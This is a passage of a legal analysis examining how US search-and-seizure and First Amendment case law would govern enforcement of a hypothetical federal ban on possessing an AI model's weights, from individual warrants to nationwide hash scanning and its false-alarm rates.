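The privacy test for a search comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents attached a recorder to the outside of a telephone booth to hear Charles Katz place bets. The agents never entered the booth, so under the older property test they had not carried out a search. The Supreme Court held that they had, because Katz reasonably expected his conversation to be private. The Court revived the property test in *United States v. Jones* (2012), after police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and tracked it for four weeks. An agent who opens a stranger's laptop and clicks through the folders carries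 out a search under both tests.

The closest case to a laptop search is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riley v. California* (2014). San Diego police stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration tags, arrested him over guns hidden in the car, and searched his smartphone, where they found photographs linking him to a shooting. Officers may normally search whatever an arrested person is carrying, and the Court had earlier allowed an officer to open a cigarette packet under that rule. In *Riley*, it unanimously refused to extend the rule to the data on a phone. *Supreme Court Solidifies Privacy Protections for Cellphone Data* (2014), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, attributes the ruling to the vast storage of modern phones and how much they reveal about their owners' lives, reasons that apply at least as well to a laptop.

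### Searches that need no warrant

Suppose that knowingly possessing a model called Heron, whose weights take up 35 gigabytes, becomes a federal crime on 1 January. In May, a woman tells the FBI that her former flatmate, Ben, showed her Heron writing a ghost story on his laptop in March, with the wifi switched off. Nobody suspects Ben of using Heron to do harm.

The agents could begin by asking Ben for permission to search his computer. They don't need a warrant if he agrees, and they don't have to tell him that he can refuse. Someone who shares a computer can often consent to a search of it, but that consent has limits. In 2001 the Fourth Circuit held that a woman could consent to an FBI search of a computer she shared with her housemate, but not of his password-protected files.

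Customs officers may search a returning traveller's luggage without any suspicion, but appeals courts disagree about how far this applies to laptops. The Eleventh Circuit allows even a full forensic examination without suspicion. In *United States v. Cano* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let officers scroll through a phone by hand but required reasonable suspicion for a forensic search. It also held that officers may look only for contraband stored on the device, not for evidence of other crimes. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, a possession ban would considerably widen officers' powers, because making weights contraband would give officers a reason to look through any traveller's laptop.

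The Fourth Amendment also allows the police to repeat a search that a private person has already made. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The agents could lawfully look at what the employees had seen. So if a repair technician comes across a folder named "Heron" on Ben's laptop, agents may look at it too.

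They probably couldn't run the model, though. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a company received someone else's boxes of film by mistake, read the labels and gave the boxes to the FBI. The Court held that the agents needed a warrant to watch the films, because the company's staff had seen only the outside of the boxes. A file name is much like a label. (Companies that check customers' files automatically against lists of known hashes raise a similar issue on a much larger scale.)

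### From a tip to a warrant

If Ben refuses, the agents have to convince a judge that there is a "fair probability" of finding Heron on his laptop. The phrase comes from *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), in which police received an anonymous letter saying that a couple were bringing drugs from Florida by car. The police confirmed some of the travel plans it described, and the Court upheld the warrant. Ben's former flatmate is a better source than that letter, because she gave her name and saw the laptop herself.

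The weakest part of her account is how she knows the model was Heron. Most chat programs look alike, and an app can give a model any name. A careful judge would want more evidence, such as a record of the download or forum posts in which Ben asks how to make Heron run faster.

If Ben downloaded Heron last year, when it was legal, the download record doesn't show that he kept his copy. Courts call such old evidence stale, but they have been lenient about staleness in cases involving child abuse images, partly because collectors tend to keep the images and specialists can often recover deleted files. Neither reason applies well to Ben. People who run models at home often replace them when a better one comes out. And if he deleted Heron in December, traces left on his drive would not prove that he broke the law in January.

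Even in abuse-image cases, courts don't always assume that people keep what they have seen. In *United States v. Raymonda* (2015), the Second Circuit held that a single visit to a page of abuse images nine months earlier did not justify searching a man's home. A download from before the ban would probably not justify a search on its own either. The flatmate supplies the missing evidence, because she saw Heron running in March.

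The agents must also connect the file to a device and the device to a place. In *United States v. Griffith* (2017), detectives investigating a killing got a warrant for every phone and other electronic device in a suspect's home, although they had no evidence that he owned a phone. The D.C. Circuit ruled the warrant invalid. Ben's flatmate saw a particular laptop, so the agents can easily meet this requirement for the laptop. If they also want his memory sticks, they should explain that he could have copied Heron onto one in a few minutes.

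The warrant then has to describe what the agents may take. A warrant for "all artificial intelligence models and related records" would include models that Ben may lawfully own, and would leave the agents to decide which ones matter. A better warrant would name the laptop, the weights of Heron, and messages since 1 January that show whether Ben knew he had the weights. Altered copies are harder to describe. The warrant could cover any model derived from Heron and specify how a specialist will test whether a model is derived from it, for example by comparing the model's weights with Heron's.

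While one agent applies for the warrant, another may stop Ben from going into his flat alone, since he could delete the file in seconds. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), the Court let police keep a man out of his home for about two hours for a similar reason. Once agents have the warrant, federal rules let them take the laptop, or copy its drive, and examine the contents later. They normally have 14 days to seize it, but that deadline doesn't apply to the examination, so Ben could be without his laptop for months.

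### What agents may open

If Ben has locked the laptop and won't give up the password, the Fifth Amendment may protect his refusal, since it bars the government from forcing people to testify against themselves. Courts disagree about whether it applies. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2019 that officials could not make a suspect reveal a password, because he would have to disclose the contents of his mind. New Jersey's highest court held in 2020 that they could, because they would learn nothing important from the password itself that they didn't already know. Federal appeals courts have also split over whether police may force someone to unlock a phone with a thumbprint. Refusing can lead to a long time in jail. Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police officer, was jailed for more than four years for refusing to decrypt two hard drives, before the Third Circuit ruled in 2020 that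 he could be held for no more than 18 months.

Once inside, agents may look wherever the thing they are seeking could be. Photographs could be almost anywhere, and since people can rename files, courts often let agents open every file. Weights take up much more space. A laptop may hold hundreds of thousands of files, but few are larger than a gigabyte, and most of those are films, games or backups. A judge could tell the agents to sort Ben's files by size and begin with the largest, leaving his letters and photographs unopened. This wouldn't always work, because someone could split Heron into a thousand pieces of 35 megabytes each, but agents should have to find some sign of that before they open everything.

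Most of the intrusion would come from agents reading Ben's messages and search history for proof of what he knew, because they might find evidence of other crimes there. The plain view rule lets officers who are lawfully looking in one place seize anything they find that is obviously illegal or evidence of a crime. On a computer, this rule could turn a warrant for one file into a search of everything stored there.

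The Ninth Circuit tried to prevent that in *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing*. Federal agents investigating steroids in baseball had a warrant for the drug-test records of ten players. They copied a computer directory with the results of hundreds of others, and argued that those were in plain view. In 2009 the court ruled against them and told judges to make the government give up the plain view rule before searching computers. In 2010 the court revised its opinion. It still ruled against the agents, but moved that instruction into a separate opinion that isn't binding. Other courts are more permissive. The Fourth Circuit held, also in 2010, that a warrant to search a computer implicitly allows agents to open every file at least briefly.

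The plain view doctrine would be less useful if agents came across weights by accident. Suppose agents searching a laptop for evidence of tax fraud notice a 35-gigabyte file called "backup.bin". Nothing about it is obviously illegal. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), an officer in an apartment after a shooting moved an expensive stereo to read its serial number, and the Court held that moving it was a new search that required probable cause. Computing the file's hash, or loading it to see whether it answers questions, seems much like moving the stereo. If Ben had called the file "Heron", the agents would have a better argument for probable cause.

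### When the thing sought may be a book

The First Amendment affects how precisely a warrant must describe the items officers may seize. In December 1963 officers searched the San Antonio home of John Stanford, who ran a mail-order bookshop, All Points of View, from the house. Texas had outlawed the Communist Party, and the warrant covered books, records and other written material "concerning the Communist Party of Texas". According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Stanford v. Texas* (1965), the officers filled 14 cartons with about 2,000 items. They found no party records, but they took Stanford's marriage certificate, his insurance policies and books by Pope John XXIII and Justice Hugo Black, who was then sitting on the Court.

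The Court held the warrant unconstitutional. It said that when officers want to seize books because of the ideas in them, the warrant must describe the books with "the most scrupulous exactitude". It traced this rule to eighteenth-century England, where the king's messengers had used general warrants to ransack the homes of writers who criticised the government.

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *New York v. P. J. Video, Inc.* (1986) that a warrant to seize books or films requires no stronger evidence than a warrant to seize drugs or weapons. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, had required more. An investigator had watched films rented from a video shop and written summaries of them, and a judge had issued a warrant for the films without seeing any. The Supreme Court applied the ordinary "fair probability" standard and upheld the warrant because it thought existing safeguards gave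 enough protection. Police must give the judge specific facts, not just their opinion that a film is obscene. The owner can get a prompt hearing after the seizure, and if police want to take so many copies that the public loses access, the hearing must come first. On remand, the Court of Appeals held in *People v. P. J. Video* that New York's own constitution sets a stricter standard, so the rule depends partly on where the search happens and who carries it out.

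If weights are speech, the agents need no more evidence against Ben than they would need to search for drugs, but they must say exactly which model they want. A warrant for Heron would be valid, but not one for "dangerous AI models" or one that let agents add models to the list as they found them. In a similar case from 1979, the judge who issued a warrant went along to an adult bookshop and decided on the spot what the police could take. The Supreme Court compared the search to those made under general warrants, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lo-Ji Sales, Inc. v. New York (1979)* recounts. Officials who wanted to take down a website hosting thousands of models would probably also have to give its owner a hearing first.

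If weights are not speech, the ordinary rule of particularity applies. *Stanford* left open whether such a loose description would have been acceptable for weapons or narcotics, so a vaguer description might be enough. Even if weights are speech, the government could argue that *Stanford* doesn't apply because agents want Heron for what the model can do, not for any ideas in it. A footnote in the opinion supports this argument a little by suggesting that police might be able to treat stolen books like any other stolen goods.

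*Stanford* matters more for Ben's messages, which are certainly speech. A warrant to collect everything he had read or written about AI, to show what he knew about Heron, would look much like the one in that case. The warrant should cover only material that bears on whether he knew he had the file.

### Records that companies hold

The police may have learned about Ben only from a company's records, which they can sometimes get without a warrant. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

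The Court has since declined to extend the doctrine to mobile phone location records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating robberies had obtained a suspect's location records from his phone company without a warrant. The Court held that getting seven days of them was a search. It reasoned that the records revealed far more than a list of dialled numbers, and that the suspect hadn't really chosen to share them, since a phone produces them automatically and most people can hardly manage without one.

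The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000, police got a geofence warrant, which required Google to identify phones that had been near the scene. Google produced anonymous data on 19 users within 150 metres. Police narrowed these to nine and then to three. Google then named the three, who included Okello Chatrie. The government argued that obtaining just two hours of location data did not count as a search, and that Chatrie had shared the data with Google voluntarily. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. It compared the location history to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them.

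If Ben keeps a copy of Heron in cloud storage, that comparison strongly suggests that agents need a warrant to get it. Crockford (2026) points out in *A surprisingly hopeful sign for privacy rights from the Supreme Court* that this isn't a firm rule yet, because the case was about location data and the remark about documents was a dictum, a comment that doesn't bind lower courts. Orin Kerr, the law professor who devised the padlock example, found the opinion surprising. He said in *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data* that people may now have more constitutional privacy for what they do on their phones than for what they do at home.

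Payment records are at the other extreme. If Ben rented a server to run Heron, *Miller* clearly covers his bank's record of the payment, and *Chatrie* distinguished *Miller* but did not overrule it. The blog TeachPrivacy objects that banks and telephones were also indispensable in the 1970s, and that people weren't freely sharing their data with those companies either. This criticism of the Court's reasoning is fair, but lower courts still have to follow *Miller*.

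A download log falls in between. Defence lawyers at NACDL read *Chatrie* as setting a test of how sensitive the data are, including whether users think of them as their own, and whether users meant to share them. Part of this test weighs against protecting a website's log, because the website keeps it for its own purposes and most users never see it. But a list of everything Ben has downloaded might reveal his politics or his health, and he didn't download those files to tell the website about himself. In 2025 Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches. Fallon, a litigator, cites the decision as an aggressive use of the third-party doctrine. It came before *Chatrie*, so other courts may not follow it.

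Agents without a suspect might ask a website to identify everyone who ever downloaded Heron. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* describes similar warrants, which require a company to identify everyone who was near a crime or who searched for a particular phrase. *Chatrie* left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant in that case was valid. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, thought it was not, because the police had chosen for themselves which users to investigate further. A request for Heron's downloaders would have another weakness, because if 100,000 people downloaded it while it was legal, the log would not show which of them still have it.

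Prosecutors may be able to use evidence even if the warrant that produced it was invalid. The trial judge in Chatrie's case found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. The Supreme Court did not review that part of the decision.

### Tracing an internet address

Most logs record an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, rather than a name. *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Valladares and Rajan, 2026) describes how police used an IP address to identify James Burns. In 2021 a girl reported that someone was sexually exploiting her online, and she knew only his TikTok and Snapchat usernames. Police got a warrant for the TikTok account, which yielded IP addresses covering 23 days. Most pointed to South Korea, but one belonged to a connection in Sparks, Nevada. Police used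 an administrative subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval, to make the internet provider name the customer, Burns. They then got a warrant for his home and seized all his electronic devices, and he received 65 years in prison.

The Ninth Circuit held that Burns had no expectation of privacy in his IP addresses or subscriber details. Valladares and Rajan, his public defenders, argue that the addresses revealed his whereabouts for longer than the records in *Carpenter* did. That comparison is a little strained, since an IP address usually gives only a rough location. The government at first declined to respond to the petition, but the justices requested a response in August 2026, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket for *James Patrick Burns, Petitioner v. United States* (2026). Unless the Court changes the rule, agents could identify the customer behind a Heron download without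 a warrant.

They would need even less help if Ben used a peer-to-peer network, in which people copy files directly from each other's computers. Weights often spread this way. In March 2023, someone leaked Meta's first LLaMA model through the peer-to-peer system BitTorrent. A BitTorrent user normally uploads pieces of a file while downloading the rest. Everyone sharing the file can see the others' IP addresses, so an agent could join and record them.

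Courts have consistently held that police do not conduct a search when they access files a person is sharing through a peer-to-peer program. In *United States v. Ganoe* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a man who shared files through LimeWire had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, because he had opened his computer to anyone with the same program. Two years later, it ruled against Charles Borowy, who had tried to turn on a feature that would have hidden his files. The feature hadn't worked, and the court held that his intention to keep the files private didn't matter.

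An IP address identifies the person who pays for the internet connection, who may not be the person who shared the file. Courts have still usually accepted it as enough for a search warrant. In 2007 the Fifth Circuit upheld the search of a man's home on this basis, although a housemate or neighbour might have used his wifi. Under a possession ban, agents could therefore search the home of someone whose lodger had shared Heron.

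### Hacking the visitors to a hidden site

Some websites can be reached only through Tor, software that passes traffic through several computers to hide each user's IP address. Police can still identify visitors by hacking their computers, as the FBI did with Playpen, a child abuse site with more than 150,000 members. In February 2015 agents seized the site's server and kept Playpen running from a government building in Virginia for about two weeks. When members logged in, the FBI sent their computers a hidden program that reported their real IP addresses. It hacked more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries under a single warrant. By May 2017 the operation had led to about 350 arrests in the United States and 548 abroad.

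A magistrate judge in Virginia issued the warrant when Rule 41 of the federal criminal rules mostly limited such judges to searches in their own districts. Some trial courts threw out the evidence, but appeals courts that considered the question generally allowed it because the agents had relied on the warrant in good faith. Since December 2016, an amended Rule 41 has let a judge authorise remote searches in other districts when suspects have used technology to hide where their computers are. The government has sometimes dropped a case to protect its methods, as it did in 2017 when it abandoned charges against Jay Michaud, a school employee in Washington State, rather than show his lawyers the program's full code.

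The FBI could use the same technique on a hidden site that offered Heron, but the amended rule only determines which judge may sign the warrant. Agents would still need probable cause for each computer they hacked. This was fairly easy to show for Playpen, since few people would join such a site by mistake. But someone who visits a site with hundreds of models may want one that is still legal, so the agents should probably wait until a visitor tries to download Heron. If they kept the site running normally, they would be distributing the weights that the ban was meant to suppress, although they could send a damaged file instead.

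If a friend had given Heron to Ben on a memory stick, none of this would have led the agents to him, because he used the model on an offline laptop. They learned about his copy only because he showed it to his flatmate.

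## Scanning every computer for banned weights

The agents learned about Ben's copy of Heron by luck, so a government serious about a possession ban might prefer to check every computer in the country. Suppose Congress required the makers of operating systems to include a small program that compares large files with a list of banned models. The program would report any match to the FBI and nothing else. No official would see Ben's letters or learn anything about people who have no banned weights.

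Scanning every computer for banned weights looks like the kind of general search that the Fourth Amendment was meant to prevent. But there is a respectable argument that the scan wouldn't count as a search under the Amendment, in which case the government would need neither a warrant nor any suspicion.

### The argument from sniffer dogs

In *United States v. Place* (1983), federal agents at a New York airport had a dog sniff Raymond Place's luggage for drugs. The Supreme Court said the sniff was not a search, because it revealed only whether the bags contained narcotics. (Place won anyway, because the agents had kept his bags for 90 minutes.) A year later, in *Jacobsen*, the case of the damaged parcel, the Court applied the same reasoning to an agent's chemical test of the white powder. It held that a test compromises no legitimate privacy interest if it can reveal whether a substance is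 cocaine and no other private fact.

In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to a driver whom nobody suspected of a drug crime. A state trooper had stopped Roy Caballes for driving 71 miles an hour on an interstate. While the trooper wrote a warning ticket, a colleague walked a drug-detection dog around the car. The dog alerted at the trunk, where officers found marijuana. The Court ruled 6–2 for the police, reasoning that nobody has a legitimate interest in possessing contraband, so a technique that reveals only contraband invades no legitimate privacy.

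A scanning program seems to fit this rule better than a dog does, because it doesn't delay or frighten anyone and its makers can control exactly what it reports. Judge Randolph compared the two in a separate opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), a case about Google's software for finding child abuse videos: "Dogs are not human and neither are algorithms." But he was writing only for himself, and about files that a user had stored with Google under terms that let the company look for such material.

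Dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Jacobsen*, Justice Brennan objected that the majority relied on only two points: that the test revealed nothing except whether the powder was cocaine, and that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in that fact. If those were enough, he warned, police with a device that could detect cocaine through walls could drive through a neighbourhood and check every house. Software that checks every laptop for banned weights would be close to that device.

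### Whether a match reveals only contraband

The rule in *Caballes* covers things that "no individual has any right to possess". Weights would become contraband only if a possession ban survived a challenge under *Stanley*. If *Stanley* protected a copy at home but not one at an office, a match at the office would reveal a crime, while the same match at home would reveal the exercise of a constitutional right.

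Exceptions to the ban would cause similar trouble. A legislature would probably let licensed laboratories and some security researchers keep listed models, so a scan could detect a model that its owner may lawfully have. Colorado's highest court faced a problem like this after the state legalised small amounts of marijuana for adults. In 2019 it held that a sniff by a dog trained to detect marijuana was a search under the state constitution, because the dog might be reacting to something legal. Federal courts don't have to follow that ruling, but it is consistent with the reasoning in *Caballes*.

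The program would also flag the teacher whose app contains a banned model without her knowledge, even if the law treated her as innocent. The government could answer that the file is still contraband, as cocaine is when someone slips it into a stranger's suitcase. That is probably right legally, but it means that some of the people the program correctly flagged would be innocent.

### Inside the home and inside the machine

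Caballes was on a public road, whereas most personal computers are in people's homes. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents in a car on the street pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's house and found that his garage was unusually warm, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. The Court held that this was a search, even though the device showed only heat. Four years later, in *Caballes*, the Court explained that an imager can also detect lawful activity, such as when somebody takes a nightly sauna. The government would therefore argue that *Kyllo* doesn't apply to a program that detects only banned weights.

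*Chatrie*, the June 2026 decision on phone location records, weakens that reply. The U.S. Supreme Court said that whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds, or on the quality or quantity of the information. It also cited a 1984 case in which agents used a hidden beeper to follow a can of ether into private houses. Monitoring the beeper there was a search because it could reveal whether a particular article was in a home at a particular time, and the scanning program would reveal the same thing. The government could still respond that the ether was legal to own, and that *Chatrie* was about what a search happens to find, while Congress would limit in advance what this program can report.

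*Florida v. Jardines* (2013) is a bigger obstacle, because it involved a drug dog. Police took a dog called Franky onto Joelis Jardines's porch, and he smelled marijuana from the front door. The Court held by five votes to four that this was a search. Homeowners implicitly allow visitors to walk up to the front door and knock, but they don't implicitly allow police to bring a dog to look for evidence. Franky was no more likely than the dog in *Caballes* to expose something lawful, but that didn't help the police because they had physically intruded on the area around the home to gather information.

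The same property rule protects belongings, which is why attaching a tracker to a car was a search in *Jones*. A laptop is private property too, and a program the government orders onto it uses the owner's storage and processor. Installing software seems more like attaching the tracker than like sending electrical signals, though the government might argue that only signals are involved. Under *Jones*, signals sent without a trespass fall under the privacy test instead. In a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie* decision, Justice Gorsuch noted that many states already treat computer data as property, and that in Virginia copying it without permission can be "computer trespass". No majority of the justices has yet applied the property test to software, and the D.C. Circuit left a trespass argument undecided in *Johnson*.

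One trial court has held that hashing a drive is itself a search. In *United States v. Crist*, in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, Robert Crist challenged a warrantless search of his computer. According to *Blown to Bits*, an agent had copied the drive, computed a hash for every file and compared the results with hashes of known and suspected abuse material. The agent browsed the pictures only after this produced five definite matches and 171 videos of suspected abuse. Chief Judge Kane ruled in 2008 that the hashing was a search because it made every file on the computer available for government review, and she excluded the evidence.

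Her ruling binds no other court, and the government could argue that a scan for weights is different. The agent in *Crist* had a copy of the whole drive and a forensic program that let him open anything on it. A program that can report only matches would show officials much less. But both programs have to read each file they check.

### What courts have decided about hash matching

Most of the cases on hashes concern technology companies. Google keeps a list of hashes of files that its trained staff have viewed and judged to be child abuse material. When a user's file matches one of these hashes, Google reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the report to the police. Under *Jacobsen*, police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant, so courts have had to decide whether this allows an officer to open the matched file.

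In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email, and nobody at AOL looked at the email. An analyst at the National Center opened it and viewed all four images. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by Gorsuch before he joined the Supreme Court, held that the center was acting as part of the government or as its agent. The center had also gone further than AOL by viewing the other three images, which hadn't matched anything.

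Later cases concerned whether police need a warrant to open only the file that matched. The Fifth Circuit held that they didn't in *Reddick* (2018), after a match by Microsoft, and the Sixth Circuit agreed in *Miller* (2020), after a match by Google. Both courts considered matching so accurate that the officer learned nothing new by opening the file. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), holding that a San Diego police officer needed a warrant because he was the first to open the images attached to Wilson's email. Google's staff had seen the same images before, but nobody at Google or the National Center had opened Wilson's copies. The Second Circuit reached the same result in *United States v. Maher* (2024), adding that a match may justify a warrant but can't replace one.

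The Fourth Circuit joined them in March 2026 with *United States v. Lowers*. Google had matched 156 files in Nico Lowers's account, and a reviewer had opened 31 of them. A detective in Virginia then opened three that the reviewer had not. The court compared a digital file to a sealed envelope, which police may not open without a warrant even if they are sure what is inside. It also rejected the sniffer-dog argument. The trial judge had accepted that argument and called Google's software "exceedingly reliable", but the government had offered no evidence of how often the software makes mistakes.

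In *United States v. Brillhart* (July 2026), the Eleventh Circuit sided with the Fifth and Sixth Circuits, leaving three appeals courts on each side. It reasoned that a computer comparing hashes is less likely to confuse two images than a person looking at them, and unlike in *Lowers*, witnesses had testified about the method's accuracy.

None of these rulings would authorise the government to run its own scan, because the courts that sided with the police relied on the fact that a private company had searched first. The Eleventh Circuit may even have made such a scan harder to defend. It refused to treat a hash as a label on a box, because a computer calculates the hash from everything in the file, and it said the hash "is the content". On that view, a program that hashes every large file on a laptop has examined the contents of each one.

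The government could reply that no official would open a file under its plan. Agents would take the match to a judge and ask for a warrant, as *Maher* suggests they may. This avoids the dispute that divides the appeals courts, but it doesn't explain what entitled the government to run the program.

Defendants have often stayed convicted even after winning the constitutional argument, as Maher and Lowers did. Johnson's conviction also stood, after the judges assumed, without deciding, that there had been a violation. Courts usually find that the police acted in good faith or that the later evidence had too little to do with the illegal search. A nationwide scan would be more open to challenge because people could ask a court to stop it without waiting for a prosecution.

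### When a company searches for the state

American law requires companies to report child abuse material they know about, but expressly does not require them to look for it. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Johnson* that Google scans voluntarily, and the Fourth Circuit added that Google has a commercial reason to scan, since customers might leave a service known for hosting such files. For these reasons, courts treat the scanning as a private search. Congress has not followed European proposals to make scanning compulsory.

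If Congress did so for weights, the companies would almost certainly become agents of the state. The main precedent is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which concerned federal rules on testing railway workers for drugs and alcohol. Some of the rules required railways to test staff after serious accidents, and the Supreme Court readily treated those tests as government searches. Other rules only allowed railways to test, but the Court held that the Fourth Amendment covered those tests too, because the government had removed the legal barriers to testing, made clear that it wanted the tests and claimed a right to the results.

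*Skinner* therefore limits how far Congress could go indirectly. A law that shielded companies from lawsuits only if they scanned for weights, and gave the FBI access to the results, would look much like the permissive railway rules. Asking companies to consider scanning probably wouldn't. But a company that scans voluntarily will mostly check files on its own servers. In 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photographs on people's iPhones before uploading them to its cloud, but dropped it the next year after protests.

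Operating-system makers might try to solve the problem by putting the scan in their terms of service. Courts disagree about how much such terms matter. Randolph thought Google's terms left Johnson with no reasonable expectation of privacy in his illegal files. The Fourth Circuit compared Google's users to hotel guests, who expect housekeeping to enter their rooms but don't expect the police to follow. The Volokh Conspiracy makes the more basic objection that a contract between private parties can't define someone's rights against the government. That objection seems especially strong if the government wrote the term and nobody can buy a computer without accepting it.

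### Inspections without suspicion

Even if the scan counts as a search, it could still be legal, because the Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches. Courts sometimes allow searches without individual suspicion if the government has a "special need" beyond ordinary law enforcement. *Skinner* upheld the railway tests on this basis because their purpose was to prevent crashes.

The limit on this exception comes from *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000). Police set up roadblocks where they walked a drug dog around each car. They stopped 1,161 vehicles and made 104 arrests, 55 of them for drug offences. The Court accepted that the sniffs were not searches, but it ruled against the city because stopping a driver is a seizure and the programme's main purpose was to catch ordinary criminals. A scan for people who break a possession ban would have much the same purpose.

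The government would argue that its goal is to prevent a pandemic or an attack on the power grid, and that arresting people like Ben is only a means to that end. The Court rejected a similar argument in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001). A public hospital had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and given positive results to the police, hoping that the threat of arrest would push the women into treatment. The Court held that the hospital's immediate aim was to gather evidence for the police, even if its ultimate goal was good.

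A program that deleted Heron without reporting it to anyone would come closer to a special need. But it would still enter every home computer, and people don't accept heavy regulation by owning a computer, as railway workers did by taking their jobs. The government might have its best chance in an emergency. In *Edmond*, the Supreme Court said the police could almost certainly set up a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack, so a brief scan for a stolen model that someone was about to use might survive where a permanent one would not.

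Homes get more protection than businesses from routine inspections. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), Roland Camara refused to let a San Francisco housing inspector into his flat without a warrant, and the Court agreed that the inspector needed one. But it also allowed inspectors to get warrants for a whole area, based on things like the age of its buildings, without evidence about any particular flat. The Court approved these area warrants partly because inspectors were looking for faulty wiring and not for evidence of crime, so a government lawyer couldn't use them to justify scanning computers under a criminal possession ban. A criminal warrant covering everyone would also fail, because it would lack probable cause for each person. The federal appeals court in New Orleans considers even geofence warrants, which cover far fewer people, "categorically prohibited," The Philadelphia Inquirer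 (2026) reported.

Inspectors can go further at certain businesses. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police without a warrant checked the vehicles in Joseph Burger's Brooklyn junkyard and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the inspection because junkyards are a closely regulated industry, whose owners can expect officials to turn up. For such an industry, a law may allow inspections without a warrant if:

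1. the government has a substantial interest in regulating the business;
2. the inspections are necessary to make the regulation work; and
3. the law tells owners what to expect and limits when, where and what officials may inspect.

Data centres don't clearly qualify as a closely regulated industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. It said it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a junkyard. Hotels needed licences and followed many rules, but nothing about running one posed a clear and significant risk to the public. A data centre that runs very dangerous models might pose such a risk, so Congress would have a reasonable argument for adding it to the list. Even if that argument failed, inspectors could still demand a company's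 records under *Patel* if the company could first object to a neutral decision-maker.

That power would cover a data centre's licences, equipment and records of its own operations. It wouldn't give inspectors unrestricted access to customers' files, because customers have their own privacy rights after *Chatrie* and *Lowers*. It also wouldn't let inspectors into Ben's flat, because running a chatbot on a laptop is not a regulated business.

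### Altered copies and false alarms

A hash scan would find only exact copies of Heron and would miss compressed or retrained ones. Ku (2018) points out in *State-Sponsored Hash Searches & the Reasonable Expectation of Privacy* that adding one full stop to a document completely changes its hash.

To find altered copies, the program would have to test how similar a file is to Heron. The banned junk-mail filter, with weights of 0.8, −1.5 and −0.2, shows how such a test can go wrong. A simple test adds up how far each weight in another file is from the corresponding banned one. The compressed copy, with weights of 1, −1.5 and 0, scores 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.4. The merged copy, with weights of 0.6, −1.8 and 0.2, scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9. If a stranger trained a filter on her own mail and got weights of 0.7, −1.6 and −0.1, it would score only 0.3, so a cutoff loose enough to catch either altered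 copy would also flag hers.

Two large models trained separately would almost never be this similar by chance. But many developers start from the same published model, and if Heron's developer did, thousands of lawful models could closely resemble Heron. A cutoff loose enough to catch heavily altered copies of Heron would also flag those lawful models.

Courts have so far trusted hash matching because exact matches are reliable. The Eleventh Circuit cited an estimate that the odds of two different files sharing a hash are about one in nine quintillion. That estimate does not apply to similarity tests. In *Johnson*, Google's software could flag videos that were slightly modified or mixed with other material, and the D.C. Circuit said it knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as a private search.

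Even a small error rate matters when a program checks everyone. Suppose it runs on 100 million computers, 100,000 of which hold Heron, and finds 90 per cent of the copies. That makes 90,000 correct flags and 10,000 missed copies. The number of wrong flags depends on how often the program raises a false alarm about one of the other 99.9 million computers. These figures are only an illustration:

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
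|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 90,000 | 9,990 | About 10 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 90,000 | 99,900 | About 53 per cent |

At the higher rate, the program correctly clears 99.9 per cent of the computers without Heron, yet most of its flags are wrong because so few people have the model. The share of wrong flags would rise as people obeyed the ban. If only 10,000 computers still held Heron, about 53 per cent of the flags would be wrong even at the lower rate.

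Justice Souter raised a similar objection in his *Caballes* dissent. He called the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction" and cited a study in which dogs gave false alarms between 12.5 and 60 per cent of the time, depending on how long they had been searching. The majority answered that Caballes had offered no evidence of such errors and hadn't argued that a mistaken alert by itself reveals anything private.

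A mistaken match on weights would often reveal to the FBI that someone keeps a lawful model related to Heron, which that person may have chosen to run offline so that nobody would know. A program that reveals this does not reveal only contraband, so it falls outside the rule in *Caballes* even if the rest of the government's argument succeeds.

The flag could also lead to a much more intrusive search. A "fair probability" doesn't have to exceed 50 per cent, so a judge might issue a warrant based on a flag that has a 47 per cent chance of being right. At the higher false-alarm rate, agents who followed up every flag could read the messages of nearly 100,000 people who never had the model.

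## Possession bans and computer searches in Europe and the United Kingdom

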